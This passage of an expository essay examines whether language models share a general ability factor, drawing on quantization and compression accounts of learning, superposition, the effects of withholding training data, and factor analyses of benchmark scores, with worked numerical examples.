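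Suppose all language models learn the same quanta in the same order and differ only in how many they have learned. Task A uses only the odd-numbered quanta and task B only the even-numbered ones. A model with 20 quanta has 10 for each task, one with 60 has 30, and one with 100 has 50. If a model's score on a task is the number of quanta it has for that task, each of these models gets the same score on both tasks. The correlation between the tasks is then 1, and the first principal component accounts for all of the variance, even though the tasks have no quanta in common.

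The same holds for ten tasks that each use every tenth quantum. All 45 correlations between tasks are essentially 1, and the general factor measures how many quanta each model has learned. In Thomson's terms, the bonds are as dependent as possible, since a model that has any one quantum also has all the earlier ones.

Even if models learn quanta in the same order, their scores on different tests may not be highly correlated. Suppose an easy test uses quanta 1 to 100 and a hard test uses quanta 101 to 200. Four models with 50, 100, 150 and 200 quanta score 50, 100, 100 and 100 on the easy test, and 0, 0, 50 and 100 on the hard one. The correlation is only 0.52, because the three best models tie on the easy test and the two worst tie on the hard one. Benchmarks that are hard for the same models should correlate most strongly.

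In its strict form, the argument also implies that no model can be ahead of another on one test and behind it on a different one. Real models break this rule. Qwen-14B-Chat and LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, for example, rank in opposite orders on programming and combining skills. Differences in developers' data mixtures could explain such reversals by changing the order in which models learn skills, which fits the finding that this order is similar but not identical across models. The factor would then depend on developers choosing similar mixtures, as it also does under the summary account.

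### Withholding and adding data

Suppose a model has learned the first 100 quanta, 50 for A and 50 for B. If the developer retrains it from scratch without any of A's text, the effect on B depends on why the model had stopped at 100.

If the model had run out of room, it uses the space A's quanta would have occupied to learn more of B's. It learns the even-numbered quanta up to 200, so B's count rises from 50 to 100. If the model had plenty of room but later quanta were too rare in the text to learn, B's count stays at 50, because quantum 102 is as rare as it was before.

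The second result changes if the developer fills the gap with more of B's text. With α = 1, A's text makes up three quarters of the original mixture, since A has the most used quantum. Replacing it with B's text quadruples the amount of B's text. The model can then learn quanta four times as rare, which are twice as far along the sequence, so B's count again rises to 100.

Adding text changes the order of learning. If the developer quadruples A's text and leaves B's alone, each of A's quanta becomes four times as frequent. Quantum 3 overtakes quantum 2, and quanta 5 and 7 overtake quantum 4. The order becomes 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6 and so on, with two of A's quanta for each of B's. If the model has room for 100 quanta, it learns 67 for A and 33 for B, so it gets worse at B even though none of B's text was removed.

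| Change to the training data (α = 1) | Quanta for A / B if room is the limit | Quanta for A / B if data is the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 |
| Withhold A's text | 0 / 100 | 0 / 50 |
| Replace A's text with B's | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 |
| Quadruple A's text | 67 / 33 | 100 / 50 |

In this example, training on A never helps B, and withholding A never harms B. Two tasks can therefore correlate at 1 while the spillover between them is zero or negative. Under the simplest bonds model, the same scores would imply that a one-standard-deviation gain on A brings an equal gain on B.

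Real subjects presumably share some quanta, so withholding one subject's text can harm performance in another. Suppose that a model needs 1,000 examples to learn a quantum, and that the texts for subjects A and B contain 600 each. Without A's text, the model never learns it. The model would still learn a more common quantum with 5,000 examples in B's text alone. The harm would therefore fall mainly on rare shared knowledge, near the limit of what the model had managed to learn, while basic shared skills would remain.

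A filter that misses some text has the opposite weakness. If a developer removes 99% of A's text, the rest still contains A's quanta, but each is 100 times rarer than before. With α = 1 and data as the limit, the model gets a tenth as far along the sequence and still learns the 5 most commonly used of A's 50 quanta. On this account, filtering pretraining data should remove specialized facts more easily than a subject's basics.

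### Room and data together

In practice, both limits probably act together. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, studied what happens when developers run short of new text and train on the same text repeatedly. They trained models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on four amounts of text, from 100 to 400 million tokens before repetition.

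The usual scaling law, like Arora and Goyal's, has separate terms for size and data, so it implies that extra text lowers the loss of small and large models by the same amount. In the experiments, extra text helped the large models more. This is expected under the quantization model, since a small model has no room for the additional quanta.

Xu and colleagues compared the usual law with a simpler one that Michaud had derived from quanta, in which

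quanta learned = 1 / (1/*R* + 1/*T*)

Here *R* is the number of quanta the model would learn if only room limited it, and *T* is the number if only text did. They also proposed SoftQ, a version with an extra number that sets how sharply one limit gives way to the other. They fitted each law to the three smaller amounts of text and predicted the losses at 400 million tokens. The typical error was 0.006 for SoftQ, 0.015 for the simpler quanta law and 0.031 for the usual law. The ranking was the same on results from other researchers.

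The good fit supports the idea that size and data jointly limit what a model learns. It is much weaker evidence for discrete quanta, because a theory of gradual learning could lead to the same formula. All of these models are also far smaller than commercial ones.

The simpler law gives an intermediate result in the odd-and-even example. If *R* and *T* are both 200, the model learns 100 quanta, 50 for each task. Withholding A's text leaves *R* at 200 but cuts *T* to 100, so the model learns about 67 quanta, all for B. B's gain of 17 is about a third of what it would be if room were the only limit.

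### Quanta that depend on one another

Michaud and colleagues treat quanta as independent, so frequency alone determines the order in which a model learns them. Liu and colleagues, who proposed the implicit curriculum hypothesis, object that this ignores how skills build on other skills. If only frequency mattered, a model could learn to balance chemical equations before it learned to count, provided balancing was needed more often in the text. Michaud and colleagues accept that quanta might be better thought of as a hierarchy in which some depend on others.

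Minniti and colleagues worked out such a version. Each quantum has a demand, which is the share of examples that need it, and a conditional complexity, which is how hard it is to learn given what the network has already learned. The time to learn it is proportional to

conditional complexity / demand

Their example is a network that has to compute *x*⁸. Learning this directly may be very hard, even if every training example requires it. A network that has learned to square numbers can compute it by squaring three times, so learning to square lowers the conditional complexity of *x*⁸.

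They tested the idea on pairs of tasks in which a "child" task combined the answer to a "parent" task with something new. When child tasks appeared 1.1 times as often as parent tasks, networks learned the parents first. When child tasks appeared five times as often, networks learned most of them first, apparently directly, without using the parents. The data mixture therefore affected both when each skill was learned and whether one was built on another.

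Dependencies between quanta reverse some of the results above. If each of B's quanta required the odd-numbered quantum just before it, withholding A's text would take B's count from 50 to 0, whether room or data was the limit, unless the network found a way to learn B's quanta directly. The version with independent quanta can't produce this harm. Predicting spillover with the quantization model therefore requires knowing which quanta depend on which. Minniti and colleagues have not tested their version on ordinary text.

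### Quanta that are hard to interpret

Liu and colleagues also object that researchers have to discover quanta after the fact, and that the quanta they find often don't correspond to skills a person would recognize. One reply is that quanta don't need to correspond to such skills. A network might divide up the job of predicting text in ways that people have no words for, and this wouldn't change the model's arithmetic.

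Without a list of the quanta, researchers can't check whether models learn them in order of use, or say which ones a benchmark needs. They then risk explaining any result by assuming whatever quanta fit it. For example, they could attribute a sudden gain to one quantum and a gradual gain to many, so neither result would count against the theory.

Minniti and colleagues looked for quanta in a small network that turned numbers into words, such as 346 into "three hundred forty six". They trained it on 300 numbers and tracked how updates during training helped each prediction. From this they extracted 13 candidate quanta and built a simplified network that agreed with the original on 84.7% of predicted words. Of the 39 small components that contributed to the simplified network's output, 23 matched a simple description reasonably well, such as the position of a word or the word before it. The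 original network tended to use the candidate quanta it learned later less often, as the theory requires.

The network was worst at numbers with zeros in the middle, such as 3002, which were scarce in the training set. This also fits a theory in which the network is missing the rare quanta. However, the researchers already knew the rules for naming numbers, so they had a short list of descriptions to try, whereas nobody has such a list for the contents of the internet.

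### Gradual and parallel learning

Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. Most abilities of language models improve gradually, and the researchers concede that smooth learning may be a simpler explanation than many hidden jumps behind nearly every task. Losses were also distributed differently across tokens than in their toy data, where predictions fell into two groups, solved and unsolved.

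In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) give a reason to expect both patterns. They trained a small network on two unrelated tasks, one ten times as frequent as the other. The network made rapid progress on the rarer task only after it had finished learning the common one, which they call the Domino effect. The rarer task took only about twice as long to learn, although its frequency would suggest ten times as long.

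Their explanation is that tasks compete for the network's capacity to change. Some training algorithms move each parameter by a fixed amount, and the gradient determines only the direction. A common task then determines the direction for almost every parameter, and the network learns a rare task when little of the common one is left to learn. With plain gradient descent, where the size of each step also depends on the gradient, the tasks don't interfere and the rare one does take about ten times as long. Adam, a widely used algorithm, falls in between.

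The resource model turns this competition into an equation. Each skill improves at a rate proportional to its share of the total demand, where demand is its frequency multiplied by the part still unlearned. At any moment, the unlearned part of skill *i* is

*C*^*p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the skill's frequency and *C* is a single number that falls from 1 towards 0 during training. Suppose that two skills have frequencies of 1 and 0.1. When the common skill is 90% learned, *C* is 0.1 and the unlearned part of the rare one is 0.1^0.1, or 0.79, so the network has learned 21% of it. With frequencies of 1 and 0.5, the less common skill is already 68% learned.

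A network therefore learns skills in strict sequence only when their frequencies differ greatly, in which case the resource model simplifies to what the researchers call the Domino model. When frequencies follow a power law, neighbouring quanta have almost the same frequency, so the network learns them almost together. With α = 1, quantum 200 is 44% learned by the time quantum 100 is 90% learned. As a result, many skills are partly learned at once, with no sharp boundary between what the network has and hasn't learned.

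The general factor still appears after this change. In the resource model, the single number *C* determines how well a network has learned every skill, so models further along in training are better at everything, even though no two skills share anything. The derivation requires a common order of learning. Discreteness makes it easier to follow but isn't necessary.

Competition between skills still causes spillover. If no capacity is wasted, the resource model implies that the rarer of two skills takes about 1.9 units of time to become 90% learned when trained alongside the common one, but 0.9 units when trained alone. This benefit of withholding the common skill would largely disappear if training lasted long enough for the network to learn both, or if the developer used plain gradient descent.

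Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, asks when data would contain separate quanta. He treats all possible inputs as points on a grid and links neighbouring points if the same rule can handle both. Percolation theory, which physicists use to study how randomly linked points join up, describes the clusters that form. With few links, the points form many separate clusters, and each cluster is a quantum. At a critical density of links, the sizes of the clusters follow a power law, which gives the frequencies that Michaud and colleagues had to assume. With more links, one huge cluster dominates, and the model learns by approximating a single function more and more finely. There is then no sequence of quanta, so the odd-and-even calculations would not apply.

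Even where there are separate clusters, a network in Brill's model learns each one gradually. It puts its capacity wherever another unit would lower the loss most. At first that is the largest cluster, and as the network gets better at it, the next largest begins to receive some too. In one borderline case, the *k*th largest cluster's share is proportional to 1/*k*, so the largest gets ten times as much as the tenth. Withholding a subject from training would then free capacity that the network spreads over all the remaining clusters. The network would get slightly better at many things it could already do and also learn some new ones.

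Brill's theory fixes α at 1 for data with many dimensions at the critical density. If the clusters are easy to learn, the loss should fall as *D*^−0.5, much faster than it does for language models. Brill tested the theory on simulated data with simple regression models and left language models for later work, so it is uncertain whether text is closer to many separate clusters or to one large one.

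All these calculations assume that the network can change one skill without affecting the others. In the most detailed model in *Physics of Skill Learning*, each skill corresponds to a direction in which the parameters can move. If there are at least as many parameters as skills, the directions can all be at right angles, so that progress on one skill does not affect the others. If there are more skills than parameters, some directions must overlap, and a step that improves one skill also improves or worsens others.

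## Compression and shared representations

The calculations with quanta mostly assumed that a network can change one skill without affecting the others. The compression account assumes the opposite. A model has too few parameters to store everything each subject needs separately, so it stores common material once, as an internal feature that several tasks use. Training that improves a shared feature then improves every task that uses it.

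### Why predicting text is the same as compressing it

A lossless compressor shortens a file so that another program can restore it exactly. It gives shorter codes to more likely content, so it needs a predictor to estimate how likely the content is. Arithmetic coding, a method from the 1970s, turns any predictor's probabilities into such a code.

Suppose that a text has three tokens, and that a language model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5 as they came up. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1. It keeps half of the interval for the first token, a quarter of that half for the second, and half of what remains for the third. The final interval has a width of 1/16. Sixteen intervals of that width fit between 0 and 1, so four binary digits are enough to say which one it is. A receiver with the same model repeats the divisions and recovers the tokens. A better model might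 have given the same tokens probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.8. The interval would then have a width of 0.32, and the code would take about 1.6 bits. In general,

code length in bits = −log₂(probability the model gave the text)

plus a bit or two of rounding for the whole text. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the code length is the sum of −log₂ over the tokens. The training loss is the same quantity averaged over tokens, with natural logarithms. A loss of 0.69 per token is one bit per token, and any change that lowers the loss on a text shortens its code.

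Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, used language models to compress data. Google DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B reduced a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.3% of its size, compared with 32.3% for the standard program gzip. Although Chinchilla was trained mainly on text, it also reduced images to 48.0% and speech recordings to 21.0%, better than the specialized formats PNG (58.5%) and FLAC (30.3%). (The abstract gives Chinchilla's results as 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech.) Much smaller models trained only on Wikipedia roughly doubled the size of the images. Delétang and colleagues attribute the large model's success to its ability to pick up patterns from the data just before the point it is predicting. This ability is a reasonable candidate for a general one, since the model learned it from text and could use it on images.

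These percentages leave out the size of the model. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla 70B takes up 140 gigabytes, so the compressed gigabyte plus the model needed to decompress it is about 140 times as large as the original file. The training loss also leaves out the model's size, so a network with room to spare can store the same feature twice without increasing its loss. Any pressure to share features therefore has to come from the fixed number of parameters.

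### Storing once what several tasks need

Suppose two tasks need 100 features each and have 60 in common. Storing them separately takes 200 places. Sharing the common features takes 60 places for those and 40 for each task's remaining features, for a total of 140. A network with 140 places can therefore do both tasks fully if it shares the common features, but otherwise has room for only 70 of the 100 features each task needs. The reduction in storage grows with the number of tasks. Ten tasks that all use the same 60 features need 460 places with sharing and 1,000 without it.

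Supporters can use compression to argue that the general factor has a common cause. Pretraining pushes a model to encode a very mixed body of text in as few bits as possible. The features that save the most bits are those that help with many kinds of text, such as features that track who did what or detect that a list follows a pattern. A larger model has room for more of these features, so it does better in law, programming and chemistry at once. The general factor would then reflect how well a model compresses text.

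This explanation is the nearest modern form of Spearman's single ability, and it would count as psychological *g* in Krakauer's terms because it comes from the training objective. It differs from Thomson's model, in which tests share bonds by chance, because training favors shared representations, most strongly when the network is small compared with what it has to learn.

### Compression and benchmark scores

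*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared 31 public models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics. It also measured how many bits per character each model needed to encode recent web pages, Python code and mathematics papers. The average benchmark score and the average number of bits correlated at −0.93, which is negative because fewer bits mean better compression. Within each area the correlation was between −0.935 and −0.953. The overall correlation covers at most 19 models, because the other 12 were specialists tested only in their own area.

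The link between compression and test scores weakened considerably when the text didn't match the tests, as when mathematics scores were compared with compression of web pages. A single ability to compress should show up in any kind of text. Code Llama 7B, which Meta made by training Llama 2 7B further on code, compressed Python better than Llama 2 70B, a model ten times its size. It also scored slightly higher on the coding tests, 32.7% against 30.4%. So a developer can improve a model's compression of one kind of text without having to improve its compression of other kinds.

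Larger models compress better and score higher, so size could explain the link between compression and test scores. Among the seven general-purpose models with 6 to 7 billion parameters, the published compression figures for web text still correlate with knowledge test scores at −0.81. One strong model, Mistral 7B, accounts for part of that correlation.

Later work found a logarithmic relationship between compression and coding ability, rather than a linear one. Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, found no clear correlation when they repeated the coding comparison with newer code models. When they used a wider set of programming tasks and gave every model a little extra training on the expected answer format, bits per character correlated at −0.956 with the logarithm of the score. On such a curve, equal reductions in bits per character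 multiply the score by the same factor, so the same improvement in compression adds more points for a strong model than for a weak one. The fit was poorer for the database language SQL than for Python, which Xuyang and colleagues attribute to training data that is mostly Python.

The largest comparison, *Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026), covers 80 models and 14 categories of newly published text. Compression of scientific papers and code had a rank correlation of −0.884 with accuracy on MMLU. Compression itself shows a positive manifold, with all ten correlations among papers, code, encyclopedias, news and fiction between 0.803 and 0.969. A simple curve in the number of parameters explained 91.5% of the differences in overall compression.

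Tan and colleagues also correlated models' scores on different types of text after adjusting for each model's general level. Models that were unusually good at scientific papers for their level were also unusually good at code (0.838), and the same held for news and fiction (0.812), but code and news were unrelated (−0.015). In the main text, they describe the adjustment as removing each model's overall score, but in a figure caption they describe it as removing the model's size. The caption is probably right. A model's departures from its own average must cancel out, which would tend to make the correlations negative, but most of them are positive. If so, models of equal size differ along at least two dimensions, one technical and one for prose.

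Another line of work asks whether loss alone predicts what a model can do. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer et al., 2025) found that the pretraining data determine how a model's loss on one dataset relates to its loss on another, while size and architecture matter little. It follows, according to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same capabilities, even though some individual tasks improve erratically with scale. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), runs with several model sizes and several ways of stretching a limited supply of text all fell on one curve relating loss to benchmark results. But *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) found that some models with similar pretraining loss had different reasoning scores after further training, and in some groups a model with a lower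 loss did worse.

For a fixed data mixture, loss alone predicts most abilities reasonably well. This is good evidence for a general factor among models trained on the same data, but it doesn't show that the abilities share anything. Learning any quantum lowers the loss, and the single number *C* in the resource model of skill learning would produce the same curve even if abilities had no parts in common. The relation between loss and abilities changes with the mixture, which counts against the view that compression is one ability.

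There is also the conceptual objection that a zip program compresses text but cannot answer questions about it. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) responds that even a zip program exploits some structure, but concedes that "compression alone underdetermines what is understood". A model could save bits by learning how words in a subject are usually spelled or by learning the subject's laws, but only the laws would help much on an exam.

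### Superposition

A language model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers that the model updates as it processes the text. A feature is usually a direction in the space of these vectors. If the list has 1,000 numbers, the space has 1,000 dimensions, and at most 1,000 directions can all be at right angles to one another. Models seem to need many more features than that. Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions, by using directions that are not quite at right angles.

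Storing features in overlapping directions causes interference. When one feature is active, every feature whose direction overlaps with it also appears faintly active. The average squared overlap between random directions in 1,000 dimensions is 1/1,000. If 50 other features are active, their squared overlaps add up to about 0.05, giving noise of about 0.22 on a signal of 1. In 2,000 dimensions, the noise falls to about 0.16.

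Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, connect this to scaling laws. In weak superposition, a model represents only the most frequent features, without interference, and the loss depends on how quickly feature frequencies fall off, much as in the quantization model. In strong superposition, the model represents every feature with some overlap, and the loss is inversely proportional to the number of dimensions for a wide range of frequency distributions. They found strong superposition in four families of open models, and the models' losses matched the prediction.

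The published scaling law that Arora and Goyal used is roughly consistent with loss being inversely proportional to the number of dimensions. The number of parameters, *N*, grows with the number of layers times the square of the number of dimensions. If developers increase layers and dimensions in proportion, *N* grows as the cube of the dimensions, so the loss should fall as *N*^−0.33. In the published law, it falls as *N*^−0.34. But the quantization model can also match that exponent with a suitable choice of α.

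Superposition differs from feature sharing. Two tasks share a feature when both use the same direction for the same purpose, so improving it helps both. In superposition, different features occupy the same dimensions and add noise to each other. A wider model has less of this noise on every feature, so its scores would rise on all tests together. Strong superposition could therefore produce a general factor among models of different sizes even if the tasks shared no features.

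### Whether models converge on the same features

If text and the world behind it have one best compressed description, capable models should all move towards it. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the platonic representation hypothesis, that models converge on a shared representation of the world as they become more capable, even when they differ in architecture, training data, or whether they process text or images. Researchers test it by giving two models the same inputs and comparing which inputs each model represents as similar. One measure is how often the two models agree on which inputs are nearest neighbours.

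Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger networks get higher similarity scores simply because they are larger. They corrected for this by comparing each score with scores computed after shuffling the pairing of inputs, which destroys any real correspondence. After the correction, the convergence in overall arrangement largely disappeared. Agreement about which inputs are close neighbours survived, but agreement about the distances between them didn't. For example, two models may both put Paris near Rome and London, but at different distances. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), it is still unclear how to interpret this contrast, partly because the measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale.

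Other critics doubt the link with capability. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) accepts that models learn surprisingly similar representations, but notes that similarity rises with performance only when similarity is measured by nearest neighbours, and that researchers disagree about what the models are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that similar patterns of correlation can't establish that two models represent the same thing, so part of the apparent convergence may be spurious.

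Even if the hypothesis were fully confirmed, it would settle little about the general factor, because it concerns similarity between models, while the compression account requires tasks to share features within a model. Two models could be identical and still use entirely separate features for law and programming.

### When one skill crowds out another

A limited number of places also creates competition. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, studied this with a small network that had to learn 32 artificial tasks of different frequencies. They proved that the best network with *N* places keeps the *N* features with the highest utility, where

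utility = frequency of the task × strength of the feature

and the strength is how much of the task's answer the feature accounts for.

Suppose one task makes up 95% of the examples and another 5%, and each has features with strengths of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, 1/25 and so on. A feature's utility is its strength multiplied by its task's share of the examples, so the common task's first five features have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.059 and 0.038, while the rare task's best feature has a utility of 0.05. A network with room for four features learns only the common task's, no matter how many examples it is trained on. A network with room for five also learns the rare task's best feature.

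The order changes if the tasks share a feature. If the common task also made slight use of the rare task's best feature, at a strength of 0.02, the feature's utility would be 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02, or 0.069, which is enough to take fourth place. Under the same rule, a common task can therefore crowd out a rare task's features or help the model represent them, depending on whether the two tasks have a feature in common.

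Tasks also compete during training. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues withheld examples of the rare task for many steps and then supplied them all at once, so that the task's overall frequency stayed the same. Small networks learned a little from each group of examples but lost it before the next, because updates from the common tasks overwrote it. Large networks had already learned the common tasks well, so those updates were weak and the networks' learning on the rare task accumulated.

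They then trained language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with two invented tasks. In one, the model had to work out which of two tokens came first in a hidden order of 100 arbitrary tokens. Only the larger models learned the tasks when examples were rare, and they also did well on pairs they had never seen. At the same overall frequency, the models learned less well when the examples came in occasional bunches.

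The researchers measured interference by comparing the direction in which ordinary text pushed certain parameters with the direction that would improve the ordering task, on a scale where 0 means the two directions are at right angles. The average was 0.10 for a model with 20 million parameters, with large swings from batch to batch, and almost exactly 0 for one with a billion. A positive average should, if anything, help the ordering task, so the damage presumably comes from the swings.

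The study is convincing about crowding out, at least for models of this size, but it couldn't have found much evidence of tasks helping each other. The 32 artificial tasks shared no features by design, and an arbitrary ordering of 100 tokens has little in common with anything in ordinary text.

### What withholding a skill should do

The compression account therefore predicts that withholding a skill from training should harm other skills that share features with it and free room for those that don't. As with shared quanta, the harm arises only when the remaining text can't teach all the shared features.

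The storage example shows how the cases differ. Subjects A and B need 100 features each, and a network without enough places for all of them stores the shared features first, then divides the remaining places evenly between the two subjects.

| Features in common | Places in the network | Shared features that B's text alone can teach | B's features with A's text | B's features without A's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
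| 0 | 100 | none to teach | 50 | 100 |
| 0 | 200 | none to teach | 100 | 100 |
| 60 | 100 | all 60 | 80 | 100 |
| 60 | 140 | all 60 | 100 | 100 |
| 60 | 100 | 30 | 80 | 70 |
| 60 | 140 | 30 | 100 | 70 |

Withholding A can raise B by 50 features, lower it by 30 or leave it unchanged. The account by itself doesn't predict which will happen with two real subjects, because the outcome depends on how many features they share, how limited the model's capacity is, and whether the model can learn the shared features from the remaining text. Benchmark scores don't measure any of these. As with quanta, if researchers inferred the overlap from the experiment's result, the account would fit any result, so they have to measure it separately, for example by comparing the circuits a model uses for different tasks.

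A rough guess from the compression results is that withholding code from training would hurt performance on scientific papers more than on news, since models that are unusually good at code for their size are also unusually good at papers. This guess could easily be wrong, because developers who collect a lot of code may also collect a lot of papers.

A firmer prediction is that, if limited room links the skills, withholding a subject should help the others most in small models, and in larger ones the benefit should shrink or turn into harm. Once a network is large enough to hold everything B needs, extra places can't improve what it learns from B's text alone, but they do reduce the crowding when A is present. In the table, withholding A from a network with 100 places produces gains of 50 and 20 and a loss of 10. With enough places for both subjects, the gains disappear and the loss grows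 to 30.

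## Whether the factor survives when release date, compute and developer are removed

A general factor can arise under any of the five accounts, or simply because skills improve over time. In the release-year example, two unrelated skills correlated at 0.8 only because both improved from year to year. A researcher can remove this effect by fitting a straight line to each skill's scores over time and keeping each model's distance above or below the line. In that example the distances are noise, so the correlation would drop to zero. If real benchmark scores still correlate after the same treatment, something other than time connects them.

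Removing the effect of model size or compute is harder to interpret. A larger model may score higher because its size gives it more general ability, so subtracting the effect of size also subtracts some of that ability. Suppose that fever depended only on the severity of an infection. Among patients with equally severe infections, the readings of two thermometers would no longer correlate, even though both measure a real fever. A factor that disappears when size is removed might therefore still be a real ability, though one that remains must be more than a stand-in for size.

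### How many factors there are

Researchers disagree about the number of factors. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three factors in the results of 29 models on 27 tasks. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found one factor in the results of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76.

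| Analysis | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors, with 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | General factor with 65.6%, and a smaller one for knowledge and reading |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | One factor with 75% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks created since 2023 | First component with about half, and a borderline second |
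| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | First component with 90% |

The percentages are only roughly comparable, since some are for factors and others for components.

A factor can appear only if at least two tests share it and the models differ on it. Burnell and colleagues included four tests that directly measure how well a model predicts or judges text, and these formed a separate "language modelling" factor. Their other two factors covered comprehension, such as answering questions about a passage, and reasoning, such as school mathematics. Ilić and Gignac had no language modelling tests, so they could not have found that factor.

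The reasoning factor depends heavily on which models were in the sample. On a scale where the average model scores 0, two large versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT scored 3.58 and 3.11, and the next best model scored 1.04. Those two models account for 78% of the variance in the reasoning scores. Without them, the analysis might not have produced a reasoning factor. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that the three-factor model fitted somewhat poorly, as they expected with only 29 language models. A second statistical method also gave three factors.

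Their three factors are compatible with a large general factor. The average correlation between the 27 tasks was 0.56, so the first component must account for at least (1 + 26 × 0.56)/27, or 58%, of the variance. Their method is designed to find factors that each correspond to a separate group of tests, which divides the shared variance among the factors. The factors still correlated, at 0.51 for comprehension and reasoning, 0.43 for comprehension and language modelling, and 0.22 for reasoning and language modelling.

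Ilić and Gignac expected four factors like those in human intelligence tests, but the model they specified gave negative variances, which are impossible. One factor alone fitted poorly. They settled on a model that combined a general factor with a smaller one for knowledge and reading, plus extra links between three pairs of very similar tests, such as European and American history. Nine of their twelve tests came from one benchmark, MMLU, and they accept that similar tests may have made the general factor look larger.

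In Krakauer's data, adding MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, cut the number of models with complete scores from 19 to 9 and the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 62%. The correlation between MMLU-Pro and HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, was only 0.04. With so few models, it is impossible to tell how much of the drop in the first component's share came from the extra test and how much from the loss of ten models.

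The largest comparison supports a general factor with smaller factors beneath it. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy and colleagues tested six possible structures on more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models on six benchmarks. They measured each structure's error in reproducing the observed correlations and how well it predicted answers they had held back, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The table shows three of the six structures.

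| Structure | Error | Prediction of held-back answers |
|---|---|---|
| One factor for everything | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Six unrelated factors, one per benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| A general factor and one factor per benchmark | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Six unrelated factors predicted the answers well but did not capture the correlations between benchmarks, while a single factor left out what was specific to each benchmark. None of the six structures explained all the links between individual questions.

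### What remains without the time trend

Krakauer fitted a straight line to the scores of 19 models against their release dates on each of five benchmarks. Release date accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance in scores, with the lowest share on the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K and the highest on the graduate science benchmark GPQA Diamond. Scores rose by about 9 percentage points a year on MMLU and by 34 on MATH, a set of competition problems. After Krakauer subtracted these trends, all ten correlations between benchmarks were still positive, ranging from 0.47 to 0.90, with a mean of 0.71. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. With four benchmarks and 22 models, it fell from 93% to 81%.

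These falls look small because the 77% is a share of the variance left over after the subtraction. Suppose that release date accounted for 60% of the variance on every benchmark, roughly the middle of Krakauer's range. The other 40% correlates at 0.71, so the original correlation should be

0.60 + 0.40 × 0.71 = 0.88

This is close to the 0.875 that a 90% share implies. (Krakauer compares the 0.71 with an original mean of 0.82, but the 0.82 seems to come from a different set of eight benchmarks.) About two thirds of the original correlation therefore came from release dates. The surviving component accounts for 77% of the 40% of variance that remained, or about 31% of the original variance.

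Even that may be too high, because progress need not follow a straight line. Suppose two unrelated skills both score 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 in five successive years. The best-fitting straight line gives −1, 5, 11, 17 and 23, which leaves 2, −1, −2, −1 and 2 for both skills. These remainders correlate perfectly, although only the date connects the skills. Krakauer found that the best scores on GPQA Diamond followed an S-shaped curve much more closely than a line, so some of the time trend probably remained in the data.

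Sampling models from a short period avoids this problem. Ilić and Gignac estimated that models had been on the public leaderboard for a median of 147 days, with the middle half spanning 99 days. The mean correlation between tests was still 0.73, so release date is unlikely to explain most of the correlation. However, the dates are approximate because developers often submit lightly modified versions of older models.

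### Whether the factor is weakening

Krakauer's most dramatic evidence that the factor is weakening, the 64% share among the four most recent models, is also the weakest.

With four benchmarks, a 64% share of the variance corresponds to a first eigenvalue of 2.56. Krakauer checked the other results by shuffling each benchmark's scores between models, which destroys any real correlation. With seven models, one shuffle in twenty gave a first eigenvalue of 2.56 or more. With four models, chance would produce an eigenvalue that large more often. So the 64% isn't enough to conclude that those four models share a factor, let alone that the factor is weaker than before.

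Krakauer also reports a second eigenvalue of 1.88 for the four models. That is too large, because the eigenvalues of four standardized benchmarks must add up to 4 and the first is 2.56. Krakauer's other results suggest that the eigenvalues for each period are too large by a factor of *n*/(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of models. Correcting for this gives about 1.41.

The evidence for the earlier fall is stronger. On five benchmarks, the first component's share dropped from 92% among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 77% among seven released over the following six months. Krakauer rules out the time trend as a cause because scores rise little within six months. But the first period lasted thirteen months, in which MATH scores would rise by more than 30 points at the average rate. The time trend probably accounts for some of the 92%, so the fall may be smaller once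 the trend is removed.

When Krakauer instead added models one at a time in order of release, without dropping the old ones, the first component's share of the variance on four benchmarks never fell below 90%. The factor could still have weakened recently, because the large gap between early and late models keeps that share high.

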